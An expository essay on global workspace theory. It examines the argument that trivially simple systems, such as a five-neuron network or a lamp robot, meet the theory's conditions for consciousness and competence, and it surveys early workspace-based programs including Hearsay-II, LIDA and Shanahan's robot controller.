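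Shevlin asks what would follow if somebody built a small workspace, and gives a reason to expect that somebody could. His reason is that sharing selected information is separable from a system's drives, senses and general intelligence, and workspace theorists have never explained why it should require complex behaviour. As a precedent, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed in 2014 that a large network of simple logic gates would score arbitrarily high on integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. The five-neuron system and the lamp robot are now possible examples for the second premise as applied to workspace theory, although it is disputable whether either meets every published condition.

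A little probability shows how much depends on the second and third premises. Take the claim that a workspace is sufficient for consciousness, the claim that the lamp robot has a workspace, and the claim that the robot is not conscious. They can't all be true, so at least one must be false, and therefore

P(sufficient) ≤ P(robot has no workspace) + P(robot is conscious).

Someone who is 95% sure that the robot has a workspace and 95% sure that it is not conscious should assign the sufficiency claim a probability of at most 10% (5% + 5%). If they are only 70% sure of each, the limit rises to 60%, and the argument is much weaker.

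### Accepting that the small system is conscious

The first way to resist the argument is to reject the third premise. Tononi did this in response to Aaronson, and other supporters of integrated information theory accept that even two neurons connected in a loop are conscious. Workspace theorists have mostly been unwilling to do the same.

In *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, whose title borrows a phrase from Daniel Dennett, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that some robots may already be conscious, though she starts from a theory other than global workspace theory. On her definition, several processes run at once as candidates for attention, and a special process is applied to the one selected. That special process does something useful, probably by putting actions in order. The object of attention also normally leaves a record in episodic memory, the memory of particular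 events, at least for a while. Bryson thinks that robots at MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Birmingham, which talked with people and picked out objects on tables, probably met this definition "in a crude, cheesy sort of way".

The lamp robot meets the first three parts about as crudely. It would fail the fourth, because each new symbol erases the last, but a programmer could add a log of recent symbols with a few lines of code. Bryson's view is easier to accept than it sounds, however, because her robots are conscious in a sense that concerns how they select actions, and few people would object to that. She sets theories of subjective experience aside and is "entirely agnostic about qualia", the felt qualities of experience. She also doubts that any process in the brain is truly global.

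*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) proposes a functional theory and accepts that a small network with the right organisation is conscious, even if its consciousness is "simple and limited in what it can represent, learn or enact". But that organisation includes predicting the world, binding information together, estimating future value and learning actions from rewards. The lamp robot learns nothing, so it would not qualify.

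Albantakis, who has helped to develop integrated information theory, gives a more general reason to accept small conscious systems. A complete theory has to specify which physical systems are conscious, and any set of conditions has some simplest system that satisfies it. That system should then count as conscious, if only minimally, and finding this odd is no argument against it. This seems logically right, since only a theory with no sufficient conditions can avoid having a minimal case. But it doesn't follow that the minimal case is as small as five neurons, because the true conditions might be so demanding that the simplest system to meet them is an animal with a large brain.

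Shevlin sees two problems with accepting that the small system is conscious, one of which is moral. People can say that a simple robot has memory or attention without implying that its treatment matters, but calling it conscious suggests that it does. It might then be wrong to switch off a machine that someone built in a weekend.

This problem may be smaller than it looks. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, philosophers commonly hold that experiences affect wellbeing by being pleasant or unpleasant. A robot that was conscious only of "dark" might feel neither pleasure nor pain.

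The other problem concerns the purpose of a theory of consciousness. Many philosophers think such a theory should organise the judgements that people already make about which things are conscious, and settle the unclear cases. On that view, a theory partly fails if it implies that a robot built in a weekend is conscious. Shevlin admits that this is the more contentious of the two points.

Pennartz (2022), in *What is exactly the problem with panpsychism?*, discusses whether devices as simple as photodiodes could be conscious, and suggests that the main problem with the idea is a lack of evidence. Conscious systems would also be hard to count if such small systems were conscious. Herzog and colleagues imagine two networks of three neurons, each conscious, and ask what happens when they are connected. The two consciousnesses might merge, stay separate or give way to several new ones. Integrated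 information theory handles such cases by counting only the system with the highest score, but Albantakis notes that workspace theory has no rule for workspaces that overlap or sit inside one another.

### Denying that the small system has a workspace

A theorist can also reject the second premise by arguing that the small system only appears to meet the theory's conditions. Shevlin illustrates this with a higher-order theory and an example in which a programmer connects a camera to a unit that models the surroundings, then adds a monitor that records which state the unit is in. The monitor seems to represent the system's own states, as the theory requires. But the theory's supporters can reply that the monitor's records aren't thoughts and the camera's states aren't sensations.

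Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defend their own theory in this way. On their account, the higher-order mechanism must distinguish sensory activity that the brain generates itself from activity that comes from outside, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. A network of a few neurons clearly can't do all this. The defence works because it makes general reasoning part of the theory, which means that any system that satisfies the theory is already fairly competent.

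Shevlin doubts that workspace theorists can use the same defence. "Thought" is an everyday word, and philosophers can argue about what counts as a thought without mentioning consciousness. But "global workspace" is a technical term that Baars and others introduced largely to explain consciousness, so nobody has an independent idea of a genuine workspace that the robot could fail to match. If a theorist says that the robot's slot isn't a real workspace, we can ask which condition it fails.

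The lists use older words such as "module" and "attention", and a theorist could reply that a sensor with a threshold isn't a module in the psychologist's sense. VanRullen and Kanai's requirement of learned codes would exclude the robot, but a programmer could train three tiny networks to produce such codes, and the result would still be a very limited machine. Shevlin raises the general problem that each time the theorist tightens a definition, an engineer may find a simple way to satisfy it.

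### Limiting the theory to humans

Shevlin's third reply is to accept that the small system has the mechanism but lacks consciousness, and to use the theory only to decide which states are conscious in humans. This in effect rejects the first premise, because the theory no longer implies that every system with a workspace is conscious.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, distinguishes a cautious and an ambitious interpretation of workspace theory. On the cautious interpretation, the theory is about which mental representations are conscious in healthy adult humans who can report their experiences. It does not cover bees, babies or robots. On the ambitious interpretation, entry into a global workspace makes a representation conscious in any system, so finding a broadcast mechanism anywhere is evidence of consciousness.

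Birch thinks the cautious interpretation is more natural, and the evidence favours it. The main experiments rely on people's own reports to separate conscious from unconscious perception. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that even if every conscious state in every vertebrate turned out to be in a workspace, that wouldn't establish the same for machines or for animals with very different nervous systems.

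The theory's developers have also been careful at times. When Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux published their simulated workspace in 1998, they wrote that they did not intend it as "an exhaustive description of a 'conscious workspace'" (quoted by Albantakis). This means they don't have to say that their simulation was conscious, and it leaves open what a complete description would add.

If we interpret the theory cautiously, we can't use it to determine whether the lamp robot is conscious, but we also can't use it for the cases people most want to settle, such as an octopus or a language model. In 2017 Dehaene and two colleagues discussed how machines could be conscious, and Birch takes this as a hint that Dehaene may favour the ambitious interpretation. A theorist who applies the theory to large machines but not to small ones needs a reason for treating them differently.

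That reason is hard to find, as Birch shows by removing systems from the human case one at a time. A healthy person's workspace broadcasts to systems for speech, planning, memory, reasoning and understanding other people. Suppose speech stops working, and then the understanding of other people. At some point too little may remain for consciousness, but nothing in the theory determines that point. Birch doesn't want to say that any broadcast network is enough for consciousness, because very simple robots would then be conscious. He also sees no reason to require every system that humans have. To find out which systems are necessary, researchers would first need to know which animals and brain-damaged patients are conscious, which they had hoped to learn from the theory.

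Birch calls the wider problem the dilemma of demandingness. There is good evidence that having the complete human workspace is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has one. Weaker conditions cover more animals but have less support. The conditions that a five-neuron workspace meets are about as weak as they can be, and the human evidence barely applies to them.

### Condition X

If humans and the lamp robot both have a workspace but only humans are conscious, humans must have something else that the robot lacks, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call X. They connect the small system objection with the objection that workspace theory explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states within a person, and that this doesn't entitle anyone to use it to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious beings. They argue that both objections assume a further necessary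 condition for consciousness that the theory leaves out.

They first respond that the problem isn't unique to workspace theory. Most functional theories describe a role that a simple system can fill, because scientists prefer simple theories. They mention one exception, the view that the functions involved in human thought are so rich that only a human brain can perform them.

This response shows that a small system meeting one functional theory's conditions for consciousness is no reason to prefer a rival functional theory whose conditions small systems can also meet. It doesn't show that any of these theories is true, and they may all leave out the same requirement. A preference for simple theories also doesn't imply that the conditions for consciousness must be easy to meet. For example, "the system can learn any task that a human can" is a short condition, but very few systems satisfy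 it.

Their second response is more useful. They ask anyone who proposes an X to show that it is intuitively plausible, that the science of consciousness supports it, and that the AI systems under discussion lack it. They are sympathetic to the objection but don't want people to use it just to end the conversation about machines. Several of the candidates they discuss, such as the capacity to think, would probably exclude small systems while admitting the language-based agents that interest them. That suits their purposes well. It also means that their four conditions, which they had presented as exactly what the theory requires, are not sufficient.

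Albantakis adds a restriction on X, which is that a minimum size, a complexity threshold or a rule that only biological systems count is unscientific if it explains nothing further and serves only to avoid an uncomfortable result. For example, a rule that a workspace needs at least a million neurons would exclude the lamp robot without explaining why the millionth neuron should make the difference. The Blums' figure of about 17 million processors is harder to classify. They chose it to match the human cortex rather than to exclude small machines, but their account of broadcasting works just as well with four processors.

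The restriction allows some thresholds. Physicists can explain, for example, why water boils at a particular temperature. A threshold for consciousness would be acceptable if a theory explained what changes there and the same explanation accounted for something else, such as which brain injuries end experience. Nobody has yet produced such a threshold for workspaces.

### How much rests on intuition

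No experiment supports the third premise, that the small system is not conscious. Herzog and colleagues state at the outset that their small networks do not exhibit consciousness, but they offer no test of this, and in their summary they write only that one "would not like to assign consciousness" to such a network. Researchers usually study consciousness through what people report, and a five-neuron network can't report anything. Giving the lamp robot a loudspeaker would not help, because, as Bryson remarks, almost anyone who owns a computer can make it say that it is conscious.

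Doerig and colleagues object that a theorist who calls small networks conscious has no data to support the claim. That is true, but without a theory, there is no data to show that the networks are unconscious either. This part of their case is therefore weaker, because it relies on the judgement that small networks are far more plausibly unconscious than conscious.

The judgement that a thermostat has no experiences may still be a good one. Every theory of consciousness starts from some judgements that people make before they have a theory, such as that a person who is awake and talking is conscious. If workspace theorists may rely on those, critics may rely on the one about the thermostat. But it is less secure than the judgement about the person, because no report from the thermostat supports it and readers can't compare it with their own experience.

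The argument's strength also depends on the size of the system. Hardly anyone would claim that a system of five neurons is conscious. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and can learn to avoid harmful things. Birch thinks it would be credulous to infer from this that the worm is conscious, but does not rule it out. Bees have about a million neurons, and researchers seriously disagree about whether they are conscious.

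Critics therefore do best with the smallest system they can find, but the smallest systems are also the least clear cases of a workspace. The five-neuron system almost certainly has no experiences, but it doesn't quite meet the conditions. Adding neurons, memory and learning would strengthen the second premise, that the system meets the conditions, but weaken the third, that it isn't conscious. The lamp robot is a reasonable compromise because it meets most of the conditions on the two lists written about consciousness, and few people would seriously wonder what it is like to be the robot. It is a problem for anyone who holds that those conditions are sufficient for consciousness, though it falls well short of refuting that view.

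The source of the intuition also matters. Albantakis suggests that people associate consciousness with intelligence because the two seem to go together in animals. Shevlin gives some degree of general intelligence as an example of the criteria people already use, and proposes including such criteria when we decide which whole systems are conscious. If associating consciousness with intelligence drives the verdict on the lamp robot, people are reacting mainly to how little it can do. They are right about that, as anyone can check in the 53,240 rows of its table, but they may be wrong to infer that it has no experiences.

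## The same argument applied to competence

Competence is easier to test than experience, so the small system argument should be more decisive when applied to competence. But the lamp robot is a counterexample only to the claim that a workspace makes a system competent, and researchers' claims about workspaces and competence vary widely in strength. The most detailed one starts from the frame problem, a puzzle about how a mind picks out the facts that matter to what it is doing.

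### The frame problem

The frame problem began in 1969 as a technical problem in AI, when programmers were using logic to describe actions. A program with the rule "painting a chair changes its colour" can't conclude that the chair stays where it is unless the programmer adds that too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, describing *M* actions and *N* properties requires almost *M* × *N* of these extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000. Researchers had more or less solved this version of the problem by the end of the 1990s.

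Philosophers borrowed the name for a wider question: how anyone can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with three imaginary robots, each of which has to fetch an object from a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room without working out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come too. The second works out every consequence before it moves, and the bomb goes off while it is still calculating how many times the wheels will turn. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

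Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought it was worst for processes that may need information from any subject. Analogy is the clearest case, since it connects things that previously seemed unrelated. He concluded that such processes probably aren't computations, and that cognitive scientists had no idea how to explain them.

### Specialists that rate their own relevance

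Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, propose that the brain uses a global workspace to get round the difficulty. They begin by disputing that a mind holds too many beliefs to search. A large store can be quick to search. For example, a program can find any item in a sorted tree of a billion items in about 30 steps.

This answers only part of the puzzle, as Shanahan's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear. A search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that doesn't explain how a system could work out that they were relevant in the first place.

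Shanahan and Baars mainly propose that many specialists compete in parallel, instead of one central process doing the selecting. Suppose someone looks at an inkblot that resembles an elephant. Fodor's picture suggests a process that checks whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reaches elephants. In a workspace architecture, a specialist for elephant shapes is always running alongside all the others. It responds strongly to this blot and wins the competition, and the workspace broadcasts its result. Because the specialists work at the same time, a thousand of them take about as long as one.

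Broadcast is the other half of the mechanism. Once "elephant" is in the workspace, every other specialist can respond to it, and one of their responses becomes the workspace's next content. This produces a single, fairly coherent train of thought in which each step draws on many computations.

Shanahan and Baars illustrate this with computer models of analogy, which have to retrieve a past situation with the same structure as the present one. MAC/FAC shortlists memories with a filter that takes little computation, then compares those in detail. If every memory has its own matcher, the time this takes depends on how complicated the memories are, not on how many there are. ARCS, an older model, gives the proposal only modest support, because part of its work grows with the square of the number of memories. Shanahan and Baars admit that MAC/FAC would suit other kinds of parallel computer just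 as well.

The closest fit is a model called LISA, which retrieves memories in parallel but works through the present situation one proposition at a time, much as a limited-capacity workspace would. It also reproduces some of the trouble people have with unnatural analogies. All this makes it plausible that a workspace could find analogies quickly, given enough parallel hardware. It doesn't show that the brain does it this way, and Shanahan and Baars call their conclusion about consciousness and the frame problem tentative.

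A more basic difficulty is rating relevance well. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each specialist could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning the workspace. The lamp robot does exactly this and still gets stuck against a wall. It fails because its ratings are poor, not because of search, since it has only three candidates to choose from.

Rivers (2018), in *Can Global Workspace Theory Solve the Frame Problem?*, makes a similar objection in general terms: the theory doesn't supply the norms a system would need to recognise that something is relevant. Schneider, in *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, is more hopeful and sketches the beginnings of a workspace-based solution. Rivers's view seems stronger. A specialist can detect that a blot looks like an elephant, but whether that matters depends on whether the person is taking a psychological test or mopping up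 spilt ink. Broadcasting the current task helps, but each specialist still needs a way to adjust its rating to a task that is new to it, which is a large part of open-ended competence.

### Sufficient, necessary, helpful or common

Read literally, Shanahan and Baars claim that a workspace is enough to support one important part of competence, "the capacity to sift the relevant from the irrelevant". Their proposal requires only a set of neurons whose state can influence many distinct sites at once, and which each site can influence in turn. The lamp robot has the same arrangement in software but plainly lacks this capacity. A fairer reading is that they were asking how a brain, which already has an enormous number of good specialists, coordinates them.

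Other researchers claim that a workspace is necessary. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the Perceiver criteria, base their case on mental time travel, the ability to imagine taking part in a past or possible future event. This ability lets a person learn from situations they have never been in. The researchers think it needs three systems: one that generates the imagined experience, a global workspace that holds the relevant parts of it in place of the present scene, and a model of the person's own attention that keeps them aware that they are imagining. They think no one system is sufficient, but that each has a "key and necessary role".

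Juliani and colleagues support this with an analysis of what the ability involves and with findings about the brain, not with an experiment that removes the workspace. They expect an agent with this one ability to be more generally intelligent, which is a weaker claim than saying that every competent system needs a workspace. They also allow that an agent in a simple two-dimensional grid might manage a form of mental time travel, so even all three systems together wouldn't guarantee broad competence, which depends a lot on how varied a world the agent can imagine.

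*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) lists five components that a generally intelligent machine must have: senses combined through a body, built-in drives, knowledge that the machine can reorganise, specialised modules that influence one another, and a central layer that coordinates them. It suggests using a global workspace to coordinate the modules. The first version concluded that a machine with all five components would be equivalent in practice to true intelligence. A later revision claims only that the five are necessary and leaves open whether they are sufficient.

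The revision also scores four systems by how many of the components they have. LIDA, a cognitive architecture built around a workspace, scores 3, and a frontier language model scores 1 at most. Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that the language model is far more capable, because they are rating architecture, not performance. So the components they call necessary for true intelligence may not be necessary for open-ended competence.

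A more modest claim is that a workspace contributes to competence. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, describe workspaces as a way of recruiting many specialists to resolve an ambiguity, and suggest that a dangerous and unpredictable world favours brains that can do this quickly. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes a division of labour in which isolated modules handle familiar situations and the workspace is used for new ones, which is slower and less efficient. If that is right, a workspace could greatly help one system and slow another down.

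Capable systems may also tend to develop a workspace whether or not they need one. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* reports that the pigeon forebrain has five interconnected hubs that are central to information flow, as comparable hubs are in mammals. Several of these regions probably don't share an origin with their mammalian counterparts, so birds and mammals may have evolved the arrangement separately. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because well-connected hubs may have no bottleneck or competition, and so may not meet any of the published lists of workspace conditions. Language models may be another example. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) calls it striking that workspace-like representations were found in models that nobody designed to have them.

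### Replacing "conscious" with "competent"

The trivial realisation argument from *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* needs only small changes to apply to competence.

1. According to some theory, any system with a global workspace has open-ended competence.
2. It is possible to build or design a simple system with a global workspace.
3. That simple system does not have open-ended competence.

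If all three are true, a workspace is not sufficient for open-ended competence and the theory is false.

The third premise rested on intuition in the original argument, but here anyone can check it. On a generous count, the lamp robot performs three kinds of task: it switches on a lamp, backs away from obstacles and saves power. Its transfer is zero because its table never changes. Because it acquires no skills, it also scores zero on the measure that Juliani and colleagues take from the AI researcher François Chollet, which divides the speed at which an agent acquires new skills by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

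This makes a real difference to the limit on the sufficiency claim, which becomes

P(sufficient) ≤ P(robot has no workspace) + P(robot is competent).

The last term is now practically zero. Someone who is 95% sure that the robot has a workspace should give the sufficiency claim a probability of at most 5%, compared with 10% in the version about consciousness. If they are only 70% sure, the limit is 30% instead of 60%. The only remaining doubt is whether the robot has a workspace.

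A defender could say that the robot has a little competence, since competence comes in degrees. But a thermostat also has a little, and we can explain it without global workspace theory.

The objection that the robot's modules are too crude for its slot to count as a workspace makes it unclear what a workspace adds to competence. If a system must have good vision, language and planning before it can count as having a workspace, then much of its competence comes from those abilities.

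The remaining option is to give up the first premise, which most researchers would readily do because they never held it. The argument therefore refutes a claim that few people make outright. It is still useful because it is easy to assume the claim implicitly, by noticing a workspace in a new program's design and concluding that general intelligence must be close.

### Insufficient but indispensable

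A feature can be insufficient by itself and still be an essential part of a set of features that is sufficient. Herzog and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they regard the features they criticised, such as recurrence and complexity, as parts of a "minimal sufficient condition" for consciousness. Such a condition is sufficient as a whole and contains nothing redundant.

A workspace may be related to competence as yeast is to bread. Flour, water, yeast and a hot oven are enough to make a risen loaf. Yeast alone doesn't make bread, but without it the other three produce something flat. Soda bread, however, rises without yeast. Similarly, one competent system might depend completely on a workspace while another becomes competent by other means.

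Writers on general intelligence often expect each of its ingredients to be unimpressive on its own. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes twelve requirements and argues that a specialised system can satisfy any one of them, but that satisfying all twelve at once is difficult. On this view, a robot with a workspace and almost nothing else is unsurprising.

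An invented example shows how much the value of a workspace could depend on the modules it connects. Two systems with ten modules each are tested on 100 kinds of task, with the workspace on and then off. One system has weak modules, such as threshold sensors, and only three of them can do any kind of task alone. The other has strong modules that each handle three kinds alone, for a total of 30. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and the workspace lets the members of a pair combine their results. In this example, only one pair of weak modules can do a new kind of task by combining results, compared with 40 pairs of strong modules.

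| Kinds of task performed | Workspace off | Workspace on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak modules | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Strong modules | 30 | 70 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only one system would conclude either that workspaces are nearly useless, if it was the weak one, or that they more than double a system's range, if it was the strong one. The average gain of 20.5 does not accurately describe either system.

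The table also shows why there may be no answer to how much of a system's competence "comes from" its workspace. Adding a workspace and better modules to the weak system produces the same machine in either order, but the order changes how much each one adds. If the workspace is added first, it adds 1 and the better modules then add 66. If the modules are improved first, they add 27 and the workspace then adds 40.

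A workspace can even make a system like the lamp robot perform worse. Suppose a programmer removes the slot and lets each sensor switch on its own flag whenever its signal passes 0.4. In the first step, "dark" at 0.6 turns on the lamp, "bump" at 0.5 puts the robot into reverse, and the robot backs away from the wall, where the workspace had kept it. A shared store forces contents to take turns, which is a disadvantage when the modules' jobs don't interfere and the modules have no useful information to share.

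Real systems with strong modules might gain much less than 40, for example because their modules have other ways to share information or because the bottleneck discards something important. Several teams have made on/off comparisons in trained networks, but *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* cautions that a loss of performance shows only that the system depends on the channel, not what the channel carries.

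### Why small systems can't test necessity

Only a competent system without a workspace could refute the claim that competence requires one, so more small robots won't refute it.

Imagine a world with 1,000 systems that have workspaces, of which 990 are tiny robots and 10 are broadly competent. No other system in that world is competent. Then

P(competent | workspace) = 10/1,000 = 1%, and
P(workspace | competent) = 10/10 = 100%.

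If a factory makes another 1,000 tiny robots, the first figure falls to 0.5% and the second stays at 100%. But if somebody builds one competent system without a workspace, the second figure drops to 10/11, or about 91%. That would refute the claim that a workspace is strictly necessary, but not the claim that capable systems tend to have one. Language models are the obvious candidates because their designers never gave them a workspace, though training may have produced one anyway.

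Small systems do affect how much we can learn from finding a workspace in a capable system. Finding one in 90% of capable systems would not support a link between workspaces and competence if 90% of incapable systems had one too. This is a real worry because the looser published conditions are easy to meet. Researchers who want to argue from pigeons or language models therefore need a definition of a workspace that most simple systems don't meet.

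## Early programs and cognitive architectures with a workspace

Working programs are a better test of a workspace's value than the lamp robot, because their designers wanted them to be useful. From the 1970s onwards, researchers built systems in which many specialised processes shared one store. Several worked well, but most performed only one task.

### Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken questions such as "Which abstracts refer to theory of computation?" about a collection of computer science abstracts. Baars later drew on such programs in developing global workspace theory.

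*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes 13 "knowledge sources", independent programs that each handle one part of understanding speech. One cuts the sound into segments, others propose syllables, words and phrases, and another rates how credible each proposal is. They communicate through the blackboard, a shared database with separate levels for segments, syllables, words and phrases. Any knowledge source can write a hypothesis there, and a monitor alerts the ones registered for that kind of change. When syllables appear, for example, the word program looks up words that contain them. It typically proposes about 50 of the 1,011 words in its vocabulary for each syllable position.

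There are usually far more actions waiting than the computer can carry out. A scheduler assigns each a priority, based partly on the credibility and length of the best hypotheses so far, and runs the highest-priority action. Erman and colleagues call this selective attention.

Hearsay-II has specialised modules, state-dependent attention and something close to broadcast, since every knowledge source can respond to what the others write. It lacks a proper bottleneck. Two of the knowledge sources limit how many words and word sequences the others propose, but the blackboard can still hold "till" and "tell" as rival readings of the same sound. The main competition determines which knowledge source runs next, not which content gets onto the blackboard. Hearsay-II probably fails the capacity condition that Butlin, Long and colleagues set, and it only loosely fits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's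 idea of competition at entry.

The program interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly. Its grammar made this much easier by allowing only 17 words, on average, to follow any given word. The task also didn't require a blackboard. Another Carnegie Mellon program, Harpy, had the same 1,011-word vocabulary but combined grammar and pronunciation in a single network, which it searched for the best match. Harpy met every target of the research programme that funded both systems and exceeded some.

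Researchers used the blackboard for longer in other fields than in speech. By 1980 they had applied it to protein crystals, images, data from multiple sensors, and models of how people read. They had to supply new knowledge for each subject because the knowledge about speech was no use there.

### The 1998 Stroop simulation

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word and name the colour of its ink. They are slower when the two conflict, as when the word "red" is printed in green, because reading is automatic and they have to suppress it. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux chose this task for their 1998 simulation because they thought the brain needs a workspace for tasks that take effort, while specialised processes can handle routine ones alone.

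*Apophatic science*, an article about what computer models can reveal about consciousness, describes the network as having four input nodes for colour words and four for colours. The network first learned to respond to each set separately. It then learned to respond to one set while the other interfered, after a period of errors that resembled the pattern in people.

The workspace units acted on the specialised units through descending connections, which could strengthen one input and suppress another. Reward signals selected among patterns of workspace activity, which were also influenced by a vigilance signal. The network thus learned which input to follow without an explicit rule. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux found that the workspace became more active while the network was learning the new task and after it made errors.

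This simulation has separate processors and top-down attention, and unlike the lamp robot it learns. But four words in four colours make only 16 stimuli, 12 of which involve a conflict. A table with 32 rows, one for each combination of stimulus and instruction, would contain every correct answer. The network learned which of two existing inputs to use. A fifth colour would have required a new input node, which training could not add.

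### CMattie, IDA and LIDA

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis used the theory to build office software. Its program CMattie read e-mails from seminar organisers, wrote the announcements and sent them out. The next program, IDA, did a harder job for the US Navy, finding new posts for sailors whose current ones were ending. It corresponded with the sailors by e-mail and weighed their preferences against the Navy's rules and needs.

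Both programs consist largely of codelets, small pieces of code that each watch for one thing or do one thing. One codelet might watch for a seminar announcement that doesn't name a speaker. Attention codelets form coalitions with codelets that carry related information, and the most active coalition gains access to the workspace. The program then broadcasts that coalition's content to all the codelets, and those that can use the information respond.

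On this description, CMattie and IDA have modules, a bottleneck and broadcast. Their range stayed narrow because programmers wrote the codelets for particular kinds of message and decision. For example, none of IDA's codelets could schedule a seminar, even though its broadcasts could reach all of them.

Franklin's group then developed LIDA, a more general model of the mind whose added L stands for "learning". Its basic unit is the cognitive cycle, in which an agent senses its surroundings, interprets them using memory, selects one coalition to broadcast, and chooses an action. According to *Embodied Intelligence*, a later article on LIDA, an agent typically learns something from every broadcast.

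Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, compared LIDA's timing with people's. They built an agent that had to press a button when a red light turned green. Over 30 trials, the agent took 283 milliseconds on average, compared with about 200 for adults. Madl and his colleagues called the results comparable and attributed the gap mainly to people's ability to prepare a movement before the light changes.

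This is weak evidence for the model because Madl and colleagues chose the settings to match known human timing. For example, the attention codelets ran every 200 milliseconds because conscious processing in people seems to start at about that time. Their model gives a full cycle of 260 to 390 milliseconds, so an average of 283 milliseconds is roughly what the settings should produce.

A second agent watched a line jump rapidly through 12 positions on a screen. When the line moves fast enough, people see 12 flickering lines instead of movement. The psychologist Alan Allport had measured the threshold for this change both by speeding the line up and by slowing it down. If experience came in non-overlapping moments, one threshold should have been half the other.

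| Time for the line to complete its cycle, in milliseconds | People, speeding up | People, slowing down | Agent, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line visible on half the screen | 95.5 | 81.4 | 96 |
| Line visible on the full screen | 86.2 | 70.7 | 84 |

In each version of the task, the agent has the same threshold whether the speed increases or decreases. People's two thresholds are much closer to equal than to a ratio of two to one. The agent does not reproduce the gap of about 15 milliseconds between the two human measurements, which Madl and colleagues regard as not significant.

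LIDA as a theory meets most of the published conditions, but the reaction-time agent uses little of it and does fewer things than the lamp robot. The agent's workspace never contains more than one coalition, and only one action is applicable, so nothing competes. Madl and colleagues also left out the modules for long-term memory of events and facts because the task didn't need them. A light detector wired to the button with a suitable delay would behave in much the same way.

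### Shanahan's robot

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, gave the workspace a larger role. He designed a controller that predicts the results of an action before a robot performs it. The simulated two-wheeled robot was in a world with a green, a red and a blue cylinder. Its camera showed only the cylinder directly in front of it.

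The controller has two loops. In the reactive loop, three motor areas can each produce a candidate action for the current image. Each action has a salience, a number for how strongly the system favours it. A veto blocks the most salient action until its salience passes a threshold.

Meanwhile, the other loop predicts the action's outcome. The workspace broadcasts the current image to three association areas, each of which can produce the image it associates with one of the actions. These predictions compete, and the winner replaces the image in the workspace. The action gains salience if the system associates the new image with reward, and loses salience if it associates the image with punishment.

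In the run that Shanahan reports, the robot starts in front of the green cylinder.

| Update cycle | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | The green image arrives. One motor area recommends turning right and another recommends turning left. Turning right is more salient, but the veto holds it back. |
| 7–8 | The workspace broadcasts the green image. The prediction for turning right, a red cylinder, enters the workspace. |
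| 11–13 | The red image activates "punish" neurons. Turning right loses salience until turning left overtakes it. |
| 14–16 | The green image returns to the workspace, which broadcasts it again. |
| 20–22 | The prediction for turning left, a blue cylinder, enters the workspace and activates "reward" neurons. Turning left gains enough salience to lift the veto. |
| 23 | The robot starts turning left and continues until it sees the blue cylinder. |

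Each cycle took about three quarters of a second, so the decision took around 17 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. Without the veto and the predictions, the robot would have turned right at once and faced the red cylinder.

Shanahan's controller does well on competition and state-dependent attention, because the current image and the selected action together influence which image comes next. Its broadcast is less complete. An association area becomes inactive when it has learned nothing similar to the current image, so the three areas rarely all take up the same broadcast. Shanahan also compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and says it should not be thought of as storing or processing information. On a strict reading, the controller therefore fails the lists of conditions that require a workspace to maintain and manipulate its contents.

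The controller has almost 40,000 artificial neurons and over three million connections, far more than the lamp robot, but its range of behavior is hardly wider. Before each run, a script taught it which actions to recommend, what it would see after each one, and which cylinders were good or bad. Someone who knew all this could have programmed the robot to turn left at the green cylinder without the 17-second delay.

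Prediction would be more useful if the value of something changed. Suppose 50 situations each have an action that leads to the blue cylinder, and blue becomes bad. A purely reactive controller would need 50 corrections, whereas a controller that predicts outcomes would need only one, to its association between blue and reward. This flexibility makes internal simulation a candidate for what a workspace needs to support competence. But it depends on accurate predictions as well as on broadcast, and Shanahan's single reported episode does not separate their effects.

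Shanahan acknowledges that the neural patterns can't combine parts into new wholes as sentences do, and that the system ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and backtracks only crudely. He also notes that he used the workspace only for deliberation, not to put together a quick response to a new situation, one of the abilities Baars had hoped to explain.

### Are Soar and ACT-R workspaces?

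Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, frameworks in which researchers can write many programs. Soar's developers mainly wanted to build capable AI agents, while ACT-R's mainly wanted to model human behaviour. Neither group set out to implement global workspace theory, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that Soar's working memory and ACT-R's buffers do so. In their view, both make their contents available to modules that otherwise work separately.

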